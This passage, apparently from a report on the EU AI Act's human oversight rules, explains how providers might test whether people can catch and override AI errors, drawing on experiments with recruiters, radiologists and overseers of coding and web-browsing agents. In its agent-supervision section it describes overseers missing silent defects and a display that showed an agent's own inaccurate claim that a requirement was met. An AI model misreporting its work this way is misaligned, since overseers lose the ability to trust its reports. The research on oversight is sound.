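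Paragraph 4(d) also covers disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and each needs a separate test. A recruiter disregards a ranking by deciding without it, and overrides it by inviting someone the tool has marked "not recommended". Reversing means undoing a result that has already taken effect. If a rejection email has gone out, testers should check whether the recruiter can reopen the application and whether the applicant still gets an interview before the employer fills the job.

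Testers should also measure how much work an override takes. If a recruiter can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in an eight-field form to override it, the extra work gives them a reason not to use the power that the Act requires them to have.

### When the overseer has to act in time

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse: one in which the system cannot produce its decision without a person, and one in which the system goes ahead unless a person intervenes.

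A hiring tool might send no rejection until a recruiter approves it (an approval rule), or send every rejection after 24 hours unless a recruiter objects (a veto rule). If the recruiter is ill for a week, applicants wait under the approval rule, but under the veto rule their rejections go out without review. A test of the veto rule should therefore include absences and busy days, and measure how many wrong rejections recruiters stop within the 24 hours. Under the approval rule, the main danger is that recruiters approve rejections without looking at them. Baum and Laux stress that putting a person in a position to intervene doesn't make oversight effective, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to do so.

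In physical systems, the time available to intervene may be only seconds. Suppose the surgical robot's arm would reach an artery 2 seconds after the software misreads an image, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to halt. The surgeon then has 1.7 seconds to notice the error, decide and press the stop button. If surgeons take 1.2 seconds on average across 200 simulated faults but more than 1.7 seconds in 24 of them, they would be too late in 12 per cent of cases even though the average is within the limit. A pass mark for stopping should therefore limit the share of late stops.

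Some events happen too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. A person cannot correct the braking as it happens but may be able to adjust its settings beforehand. For the robot, the equivalent would be a limit on the arm's force. The provider would then have to test that limit, because it would no longer learn much about the risk by testing the surgeon's reflexes.

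### Two people for biometric matches

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's text. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could matter a great deal, because face recognition is especially consequential in these fields.

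A document check can confirm that two names appear under each match, but not that the second person did more than repeat the first one's answer. To test this, the provider could give two reviewers the same 200 false matches. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of them, or 10 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would be expected to confirm the same false match about 2 times, or in 1 per cent of cases. If they both confirm the same 14 instead, the second review has removed only 6 of the first reviewer's 20 mistakes.

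The overlap doesn't prove copying, because two careful people may mistake the same lookalike for a match. The provider can repeat the test with comparable pairs whose members cannot see each other's answers. If the overlap falls from 14 to 5, copying probably explains much of the difference, and hiding the first answer would be an easy improvement. The provider should also include true matches, because if each reviewer independently confirms 90 per cent of them, both will confirm only 81 per cent.

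Adding a second overseer can weaken oversight if each relies on the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to a hiring case, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of the two formally designated overseers was responsible.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments. Its sample checklist covers whether overseers know of their tendency to overtrust AI, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors already use such checklists, which are quick and cheap, but oversight can pass them without reducing any risk.

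A longer list wouldn't necessarily solve this. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that one could add requirements endlessly, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and after something goes wrong a company can still defend its arrangement as the best possible.

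In a user study, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should. This measures effectiveness directly, but it takes a lot of time and needs people who know how to run such studies. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the provider wants 50 wrong ones in the test, it needs 1,000 recommendations. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take one recruiter 33 hours.

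The results of an oversight test may not transfer to other settings. The supervisor of a self-driving car may have to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need training in moral reasoning. Even within hiring, a result from a large company's recruitment department may not hold for a warehouse manager who hires twice a year. The provider also has to decide whether an update to the tool makes the last study obsolete.

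Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so it would be better to require experiments wherever an unnoticed mistake would do serious harm, whatever the checklist shows.

The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues shows how easily evaluating oversight can become a checklist exercise. All seven of its checks for human oversight are controls, which examine processes and safeguards, rather than empirical tests. Three of them, grouped under user autonomy, hardly concern overseers: informed consent, adjustable preferences, and the choice to turn AI functions on or off. Two others cover organisational governance and audit trails. The remaining two cover whether an operator can take control at any time, and whether operators can supervise the system and intervene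 when necessary.

That last question could easily be tested in an experiment, so classifying it as a control seems to be a choice more than a necessity. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their mapping as exhaustive, and they regard controls and tests as complementary. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, goes further and argues that someone should test, for each high-risk application, whether people can benefit from good advice and ignore or correct bad advice.

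### Spain's "forced error" mode

The Spanish AI supervisor's guideline (AESIA, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to test for automation bias. In a "forced error" mode, the system is set to produce some wrong outputs so that testers can see how people respond. AESIA wrote the non-binding guideline with companies and experts in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial programme, and revised it on 10 December 2025.

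The provider builds the test mode, and the deployer uses it before introducing the system and again as a training exercise. In one of AESIA's examples, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system for public aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

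This division of labour deals with part of the transfer problem. The provider knows how its system tends to fail and can prepare realistic mistakes, while each employer can test its own recruiters under its own workload. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted mistake in real use could lead to a wrong decision. However, people who know they are being tested may look harder than they would in ordinary work.

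AESIA gives forced errors less weight in its list of documents. Only one of the 32 items for providers and deployers covers them, and it is a set of manuals describing the function. None of the items is a record of how people responded to the errors, so a company could complete the list without ever switching the function on.

The guideline also usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. But a recruiter who has to give more approvals in an hour has less time to consider each one. A provider that follows this advice should therefore test people with as many approvals per hour as they will face in actual use.

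### What the draft European standard covers

CEN-CENELEC has drafted a separate standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published the English version on 7 August 2026, and the CEN-CENELEC draft was open for comment until 7 October. According to the British standards body BSI's page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

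The contents list of the CEN-CENELEC draft suggests that the draft covers much more than stop buttons. The part on risk management includes clauses on the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, it has clauses on the conditions for doing so and on "limitations on residual risk". It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on the transition to a safe state. For biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of reviewers and the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs.

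One clause is titled "Testing for automation bias". If it is kept and requires observing people, a provider that wants the presumption of conformity could no longer rely on a warning and a training certificate. But the clause shares one page with several others, so it can hardly describe an experiment in detail. Providers will probably still have to decide for themselves how many overseers to test, which mistakes to plant and what score counts as a pass.

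The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are also drafting guidance on human oversight, numbered 42105. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists the draft, which was open for comment until February 2026. International guidance doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

### Counting wrong overrides as well as missed errors

Whatever the standard requires, the provider needs a way to score overseers. The share of mistakes they catch is not enough, because an overseer who overrides every output catches every mistake. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying judgements based on uncertain evidence. It measures separately how well overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and how readily they report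 an error (response bias).

Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer's decisions are as follows:

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong recommendations | 30 caught | 20 missed |
| 950 right recommendations | 95 wrongly overridden | 855 accepted |

The hit rate *H* is 30 of 50, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate *F* is 95 of 950, or 0.10. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

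sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Since *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, *d′* is about 1.5. If the overseer overrode right and wrong recommendations equally often, *d′* would be zero. The criterion is about 0.5, and a positive value means the overseer leans towards accepting recommendations.

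A more suspicious overseer might catch 42 of the 50 mistakes but also override 285 of the 950 right recommendations. Sensitivity is still about 1.5, so this overseer is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and just overrides more often. Yet a test that counted only caught mistakes would rank the suspicious overseer far ahead. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that suspicion alone doesn't earn a better score.

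The recruiter trial in the section on risk management had this weakness. It counted the qualified applicants whom recruiters rescued (60 of 300 in the retest) but not the unqualified ones they invited by mistake. If recruiters had also invited 135 of the 2,700 unqualified applicants in the trial, *d′* would be only about 0.8.

#### When an overseer does more harm than good

Without oversight, the system in the example makes 50 errors. With the first overseer, 20 of those remain and 95 new ones appear, which more than doubles the total to 115.

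Oversight may still be worthwhile when the overseer prevents 30 errors and causes 95, but only if a missed error does more than 95 / 30, or about 3.2, times as much harm as a wrong override. If a missed error means that a qualified person loses a chance of a job, and a wrong override means an unnecessary interview, many people would judge the missed error to be that much worse, though an employer that counts only its own costs might not.

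The ratio depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong recommendations, then:

break-even cost ratio = *F*(1 − *e*) / (*H* · *e*)

The better a system is, the harder it is for a person of given ability to improve on it. In the tested version of the CV-screening tool, only 35 of 8,470 applicants marked "not recommended" were qualified. A reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would improve on those results only if a missed error were more than about 40 times as harmful as a wrong override.

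Telling the overseer to be more cautious about stepping in wouldn't help much. The best criterion depends on the error rate and on how bad each kind of error is. When both kinds are equally bad and 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the overseer should step in only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely for a wrong recommendation as for a right one (950 / 50). The overseer in the example steps in at about 2.2. Under the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, an overseer who waited for 19 would catch about 6 mistakes and cause about 3. The total number of errors would fall only from 50 to 47 after the overseer had read 1,000 applications.

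A real improvement requires higher sensitivity. If a clearer screen let the overseer catch 40 of the 50 mistakes while wrongly overriding only 19 right recommendations, *d′* would rise to about 2.9 and total errors would fall to 29. Providers have some influence over sensitivity. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which the design of the information people received before and during the task significantly changed how well they detected errors.

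#### Small samples and disputed answers

A few dozen mistakes are too few for a precise score. If an overseer catches 30 of 50, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent. If the overseer catches all or none of them, *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, but this gives an overseer who accepts all 1,000 recommendations a *d′* of about 0.9, even though that person has detected nothing. The technical file should therefore include the raw counts.

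The method also requires a correct answer against which to score overseers. This is easy to establish when the tool has misread a certificate, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that anyone testing whether overseers detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss an example in which a provider treats outcomes as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold, but interviewing one more woman would have reversed the result, so the employer may reasonably judge the process fair.

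Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer isn't bound by the provider's rule and must consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on fixed percentages. If a test used the provider's rule as its answer key, an overseer who followed the law could lose points for disagreeing with the provider.

### Whether the law can require awareness

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty to make overseers aware of it will work as written, because awareness is an internal state and is hard to prove or disprove. They expect many providers to just display a notice about the bias. They think this isn't enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and nobody can know whether a measure is effective without checking whether it achieved its goal.

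Proving a violation after the fact would be difficult. One bad decision rarely shows that the overseer relied too much on the system, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. Re-enacting the situation in an experiment would probably cost too much, and often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told or look for suspiciously fast decisions in the logs.

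Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 places the duty only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. Automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which the deployer largely controls. A provider's carefully designed warning could still fail because an employer allows only ten seconds per application. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty, since the Act requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and support. However, the Act doesn't expressly connect that requirement with automation bias.

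Because the Act warns only against relying too much on AI, a provider may find it safest to make overseers distrust the system. Overseers would then override correct recommendations more often, which would harm deployers and the people affected.

One way to address the problem of proof is to test awareness through behaviour. If the purpose of awareness is to stop people from following bad advice, evaluators can measure whether they follow it less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is how often people accept AI advice that differs from their first judgement, calculated separately for right and wrong advice. Where people gave no first judgement, the paper compares their decisions with those of a group that had no AI.

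Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool randomly gives half of a group of recruiters a course on automation bias. Recruiters who don't take the course accept 70 per cent of the tool's right advice and 45 per cent of its wrong advice. If those who take it accept 68 and 25 per cent, the course has made them better at telling right advice from wrong. If they accept 40 and 25 per cent, the course has mostly made them distrust the tool. A questionnaire might show the same high awareness of automation bias in both cases.

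Testing before release also avoids some difficulties that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. The testers planted the mistakes, so they know the right answers, and they can collect hundreds of decisions rather than debating a single one. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would prescribe something so costly for every high-risk system. They suggest that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, or include a checklist that psychologists have verified.

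A provider might reduce over-reliance without making recruiters aware of automation bias, for example by hiding the tool's score until they have entered their own judgement. On a literal reading of Article 14, the provider would also have to tell them about the bias. Telling them takes little effort, and the provider can then test whether the notice changes anything.

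## What experiments show about human overseers

Article 14 relies on people to prevent some of the harm that high-risk systems would otherwise cause. Researchers have tested this kind of oversight in experiments with recruiters, bankers, doctors and programmers. In many of the experiments, people missed a large share of the AI's mistakes, and some made results worse by overriding good advice. But results vary too much between tasks for a single success rate to describe human oversight.

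### Recruiters and bankers with a biased AI

The experiment closest to the CV-screening tool comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether oversight by 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany prevented discrimination.

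To get applicants whose performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. The same people received money from an investment and decided how much to pay back to the lender, which stood in for a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

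Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower repaid more.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice.

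Participants did not blindly follow either kind of AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with the AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues see the main problem as too little reliance on AI rather than too much, because people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own biases. A provider that guards only against automation bias would not address this problem.

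The professionals in the generic group discriminated even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the AI might lead them to do so. This is discouraging for Article 14's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. But every professional in that group got the warning, so nobody knows whether they would have discriminated more without it.

The experiment used adding up numbers as a stand-in for warehouse work, and the professionals saw six characteristics per applicant instead of a CV. They were also paid for picking good performers, not for being fair. That incentive is somewhat realistic. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed their work, and participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and regretted that they rarely learn whether a decision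 was right.

EU Policy Lab's research summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for oversight of the whole system, including the employer's rules and continuous monitoring of outcomes, rather than relying on individuals. One reason to agree is that a recruiter who compares two applicants at a time can hardly see a pattern across thousands of them.

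*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well the model worked overall.

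### When people make a good system worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

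People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered its performance (*g* = −0.54). One research team in the pool ran the same set-up on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

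Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The doctors scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

All these systems are now outdated, but the pattern may matter more for their successors. As AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where people made the results worse. The calculation in the previous section also suggests this, since a reviewer of a given ability finds it harder to improve on a system that makes few mistakes.

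The meta-analysis still does not settle whether Article 14 can work. Most of the experiments measured average performance, whereas the article aims to reduce harm, and an overseer can reduce harm while lowering accuracy. The average result is also a poor guide to any one product, because the results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of this variation comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

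### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting mistakes in the AI's advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product had suggested the categories, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

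*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging arteries, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Both experiments grouped the readers by experience:

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false alarm from AI |
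|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderate | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| High | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

Experience helped in both cases, but it fully protected only the readers of brain scans, and each percentage for them is based on 30 readings. The mammogram figures compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones, with no unassisted baseline, so part of the drop may reflect how much the correct suggestions had helped.

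People can also go wrong when the AI misses something. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. An oversight test that includes only false alarms would not reveal this weakness.

Automation bias can exist even where AI helps on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects held at every error rate, the students would gain on average unless the AI was wrong more than about 58 per cent of the time. A provider that reported only the average improvement would hide the fact that students did worst when the AI was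 wrong, which is when the system needs an overseer.

### A screening trial in which the combination worked

Unlike these experiments, the Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in real care, randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Without AI, two radiologists read each examination. With AI, the software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped them find suspicious areas.

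The AI-supported group did better on most measures:

- Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to Sánchez.
- Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers instead of 73.8 per cent.
- Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups.
- Cancers that came to light between screening rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76.

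The last figure was the trial's main test. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20 per cent more of these cancers, much as Article 9 asks providers to set thresholds before testing. The observed ratio was 0.88, and the upper confidence bound was 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

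MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not isolate how radiologists dealt with the AI's mistakes, so it does not refute the experiments on automation bias. Some radiologists may have trusted the AI too much while the programme as a whole still improved. The trial also covered one country and one AI product, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

It does show that the division of work matters. In MASAI, the software helped decide where a second reading would be most useful. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it could not bias their first judgement. The AI acted as a third reader, and any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion. Three readers did better than the conventional arrangement.

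Overseers' skills may also change after a system is released. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Before the introduction, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, tests done before the system's release would not have detected it.

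### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a whole task by itself, such as writing a program or searching the web. Its overseer reviews finished work or a long record of steps instead of a single recommendation.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills a coding agent and six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told the participants that passing the checks did not prove the code correct.

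The participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though these groups had only seven and six members. People with more experience of AI agents did no better. Success rates varied by task from 8 to 75 per cent.

The experiment also casts doubt on activity logs as evidence of oversight. Typing speed, cursor movements and heart rate did not distinguish people who resolved a defect from those who missed it. Those who resolved it spent more of their time not typing (62 per cent against 43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading. An employer that judged overseers by how much they typed or clicked could therefore reward the wrong people.

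More information about an agent's work does not necessarily help the people overseeing it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers were wrong. For some answers, participants saw the agent's ordinary record of steps, and for others they saw a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

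Participants judged 73 per cent of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77 per cent with the new display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display. The display relied on the agent's own account without checking it, so a green tick appeared even beside a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

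*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and must supervise agents while they work. That may be right, but participants in the browser study could inspect every step and still missed errors. It is also unclear how far such results apply to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that research on how people oversee AI in practice is only beginning.

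### Which remedies help people catch errors

Explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was are the most popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference to the combined performance of human and AI across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

Explanations may work better if people also find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants received such feedback in only ten. When people got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback,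 so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

The coding experiment also hints that feedback may help overseers. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Everyone saw their results, though, so the improvement could have come from practice alone. Recruiters get no such feedback on the people they reject, but a provider could let them practise on old applications that experienced colleagues have already judged.

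Training does not fully protect people from bad AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes an attempt to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms, and reports no significant difference between the four groups.

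Seeded errors, which the Spanish supervisor recommends, might sharpen people's attention for a short time. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The numbers are very small, and the visible failures were not meant as training. If the effect is real, an annual exercise with planted errors would do little to keep a recruiter alert during the rest of the year.

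Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This does not establish that a forced delay, such as locking the "accept" button for a minute, would help people catch defects. Someone who finds a defect needs time to repair it, so the extra minutes may be a result of success rather than its cause. To find out whether a delay helps, a provider would have to assign it at random.

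Changing the order of work looks more promising than showing overseers more information on the screen. Both screening arrangements described above changed the order, one by directing the second reader to the riskiest examinations and the other by hiding the AI's answer. But neither study measured whether people became better at catching the AI's errors.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

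In 2022, the researcher Ben Green drew on evidence of this kind to criticize policies that let algorithms help governments make decisions about citizens and require an official to oversee them. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which quotes his argument at length, Green thinks these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do this oversight. If they can't, he argues, the policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person is supposedly checking it. They also let an agency "shirk accountability for any harms that result", since it can blame the official who failed to step in.

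Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. They point out that companies can even benefit under EU law from adding a token reviewer, because some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions.

One reply is that the AI Act imposes human oversight on top of its other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully release a hiring tool that it could easily have improved and leave recruiters to deal with the remaining problems.

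This answers much of Green's first point, but only if providers measure what their overseers achieve. The latest version of the CV-screening tool wrongly marks 3.5 per cent of qualified applicants "not recommended". Recruiters in the trial corrected 20 per cent of such mistakes, which would leave 2.8 per cent wrongly rejected. A provider that assumed recruiters correct half of them would report 1.75 per cent, making the tool look safer than it is, which is the problem Green warned about.

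*Better together* defends human involvement on other grounds, as a normative and political choice that societies may keep even if machines become able to do the overseeing. Many people would want a person to decide whether they get a job. That preference is a reason to involve someone, but it doesn't show that the person prevents harm, as Article 14 requires.

The best reply to the discouraging evidence is that most of it concerns one arrangement, in which a person checks the AI's advice at the end. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that people and AI handled different parts. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), though it could be due to chance. MASAI suggests that other arrangements can do better than a final check,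 but many hiring tools still rely on one.

Green's point about blame is harder to answer. An employer can still give a recruiter 200 applications to review in an afternoon and blame the recruiter for missing an error in one of them. A realistic test would at least show whether anyone could have done the job under those conditions.

### What a provider can conclude about its own system

This research gives the provider of a hiring tool good reason to include inexperienced recruiters in its tests, to plant errors in which the tool misses a qualification as well as errors in which it reports a false one, and to measure how recruiters decide without the tool. The provider also has good reason not to accept recruiters' confidence as proof that they checked properly.

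A success rate from one experiment cannot be assumed for another product, since even within the coding experiment the rate depended heavily on the task. Langer and colleagues suggest that oversight requirements may need to draw on meta-analyses. These could help standards bodies choose between general approaches, but an average would be a poor substitute for testing a single product. The success of MASAI also does not show that a tool for ranking warehouse workers will work well, and the mammogram experiment does not prove that recruiters will follow bad advice.

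The AI was also wrong more often in these experiments than in real hiring. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment met wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 test cases, a third of the coding tasks had silent defects, and half of the browser agent's answers were wrong. Among the applicants whom the CV-screening tool marks "not recommended", only about one in 242 is qualified. A recruiter who has opened 100 of these CVs without finding a qualified applicant may reasonably stop looking, and none of these experiments shows what happens after that.

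The provider can't easily fill this gap in a laboratory. A test with 50 wrongly marked applicants at their natural frequency would require its recruiters to read about 12,100 CVs, which would take about 400 hours at two minutes each. If the provider plants more mistakes to save time, it learns how recruiters behave when mistakes are common, not when they are as rare as in actual use.

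## Testing in real conditions and after release

A test result describes a system only under the conditions of the test, which differ from real use in important ways. When a hiring system is in real use, mistakes are rarer than in the test, recruiters have other work to do, and applicants vary from one employer to the next.

In its latest test, the CV-screening tool wrongly marked 35 of 1,000 qualified applicants "not recommended", within the provider's limit of 5 per cent. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 had foreign certificates and that the tool wrongly marked 7 of them. The error rate was then 14 per cent for this group and 2.95 per cent for everyone else (28 of 950). At an employer near a large port, 20 per cent of qualified applicants have foreign certificates, so the expected error rate is:

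0.20 × 14% + 0.80 × 2.95% = 5.2%

The same tool exceeds the limit here. Seven mistakes among 50 people are limited evidence, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The provider can't find out by rerunning the old test.

According to a note in the iTeh Standards extract from the draft standard on risk management, performance "is evaluated in the context of use". The contents list includes separate clauses on real-world testing and on collecting information after release. Article 72 of the Act goes further by requiring the provider to keep evaluating the system's compliance for as long as the system is in use.

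### Testing on real applicants before release

Testing in real-world conditions means temporarily using a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether it complies with the Act. If the provider meets the Act's conditions, such a test doesn't count as releasing the system. An employer could therefore test the CV-screening tool on real vacancies before it has passed its conformity assessment.

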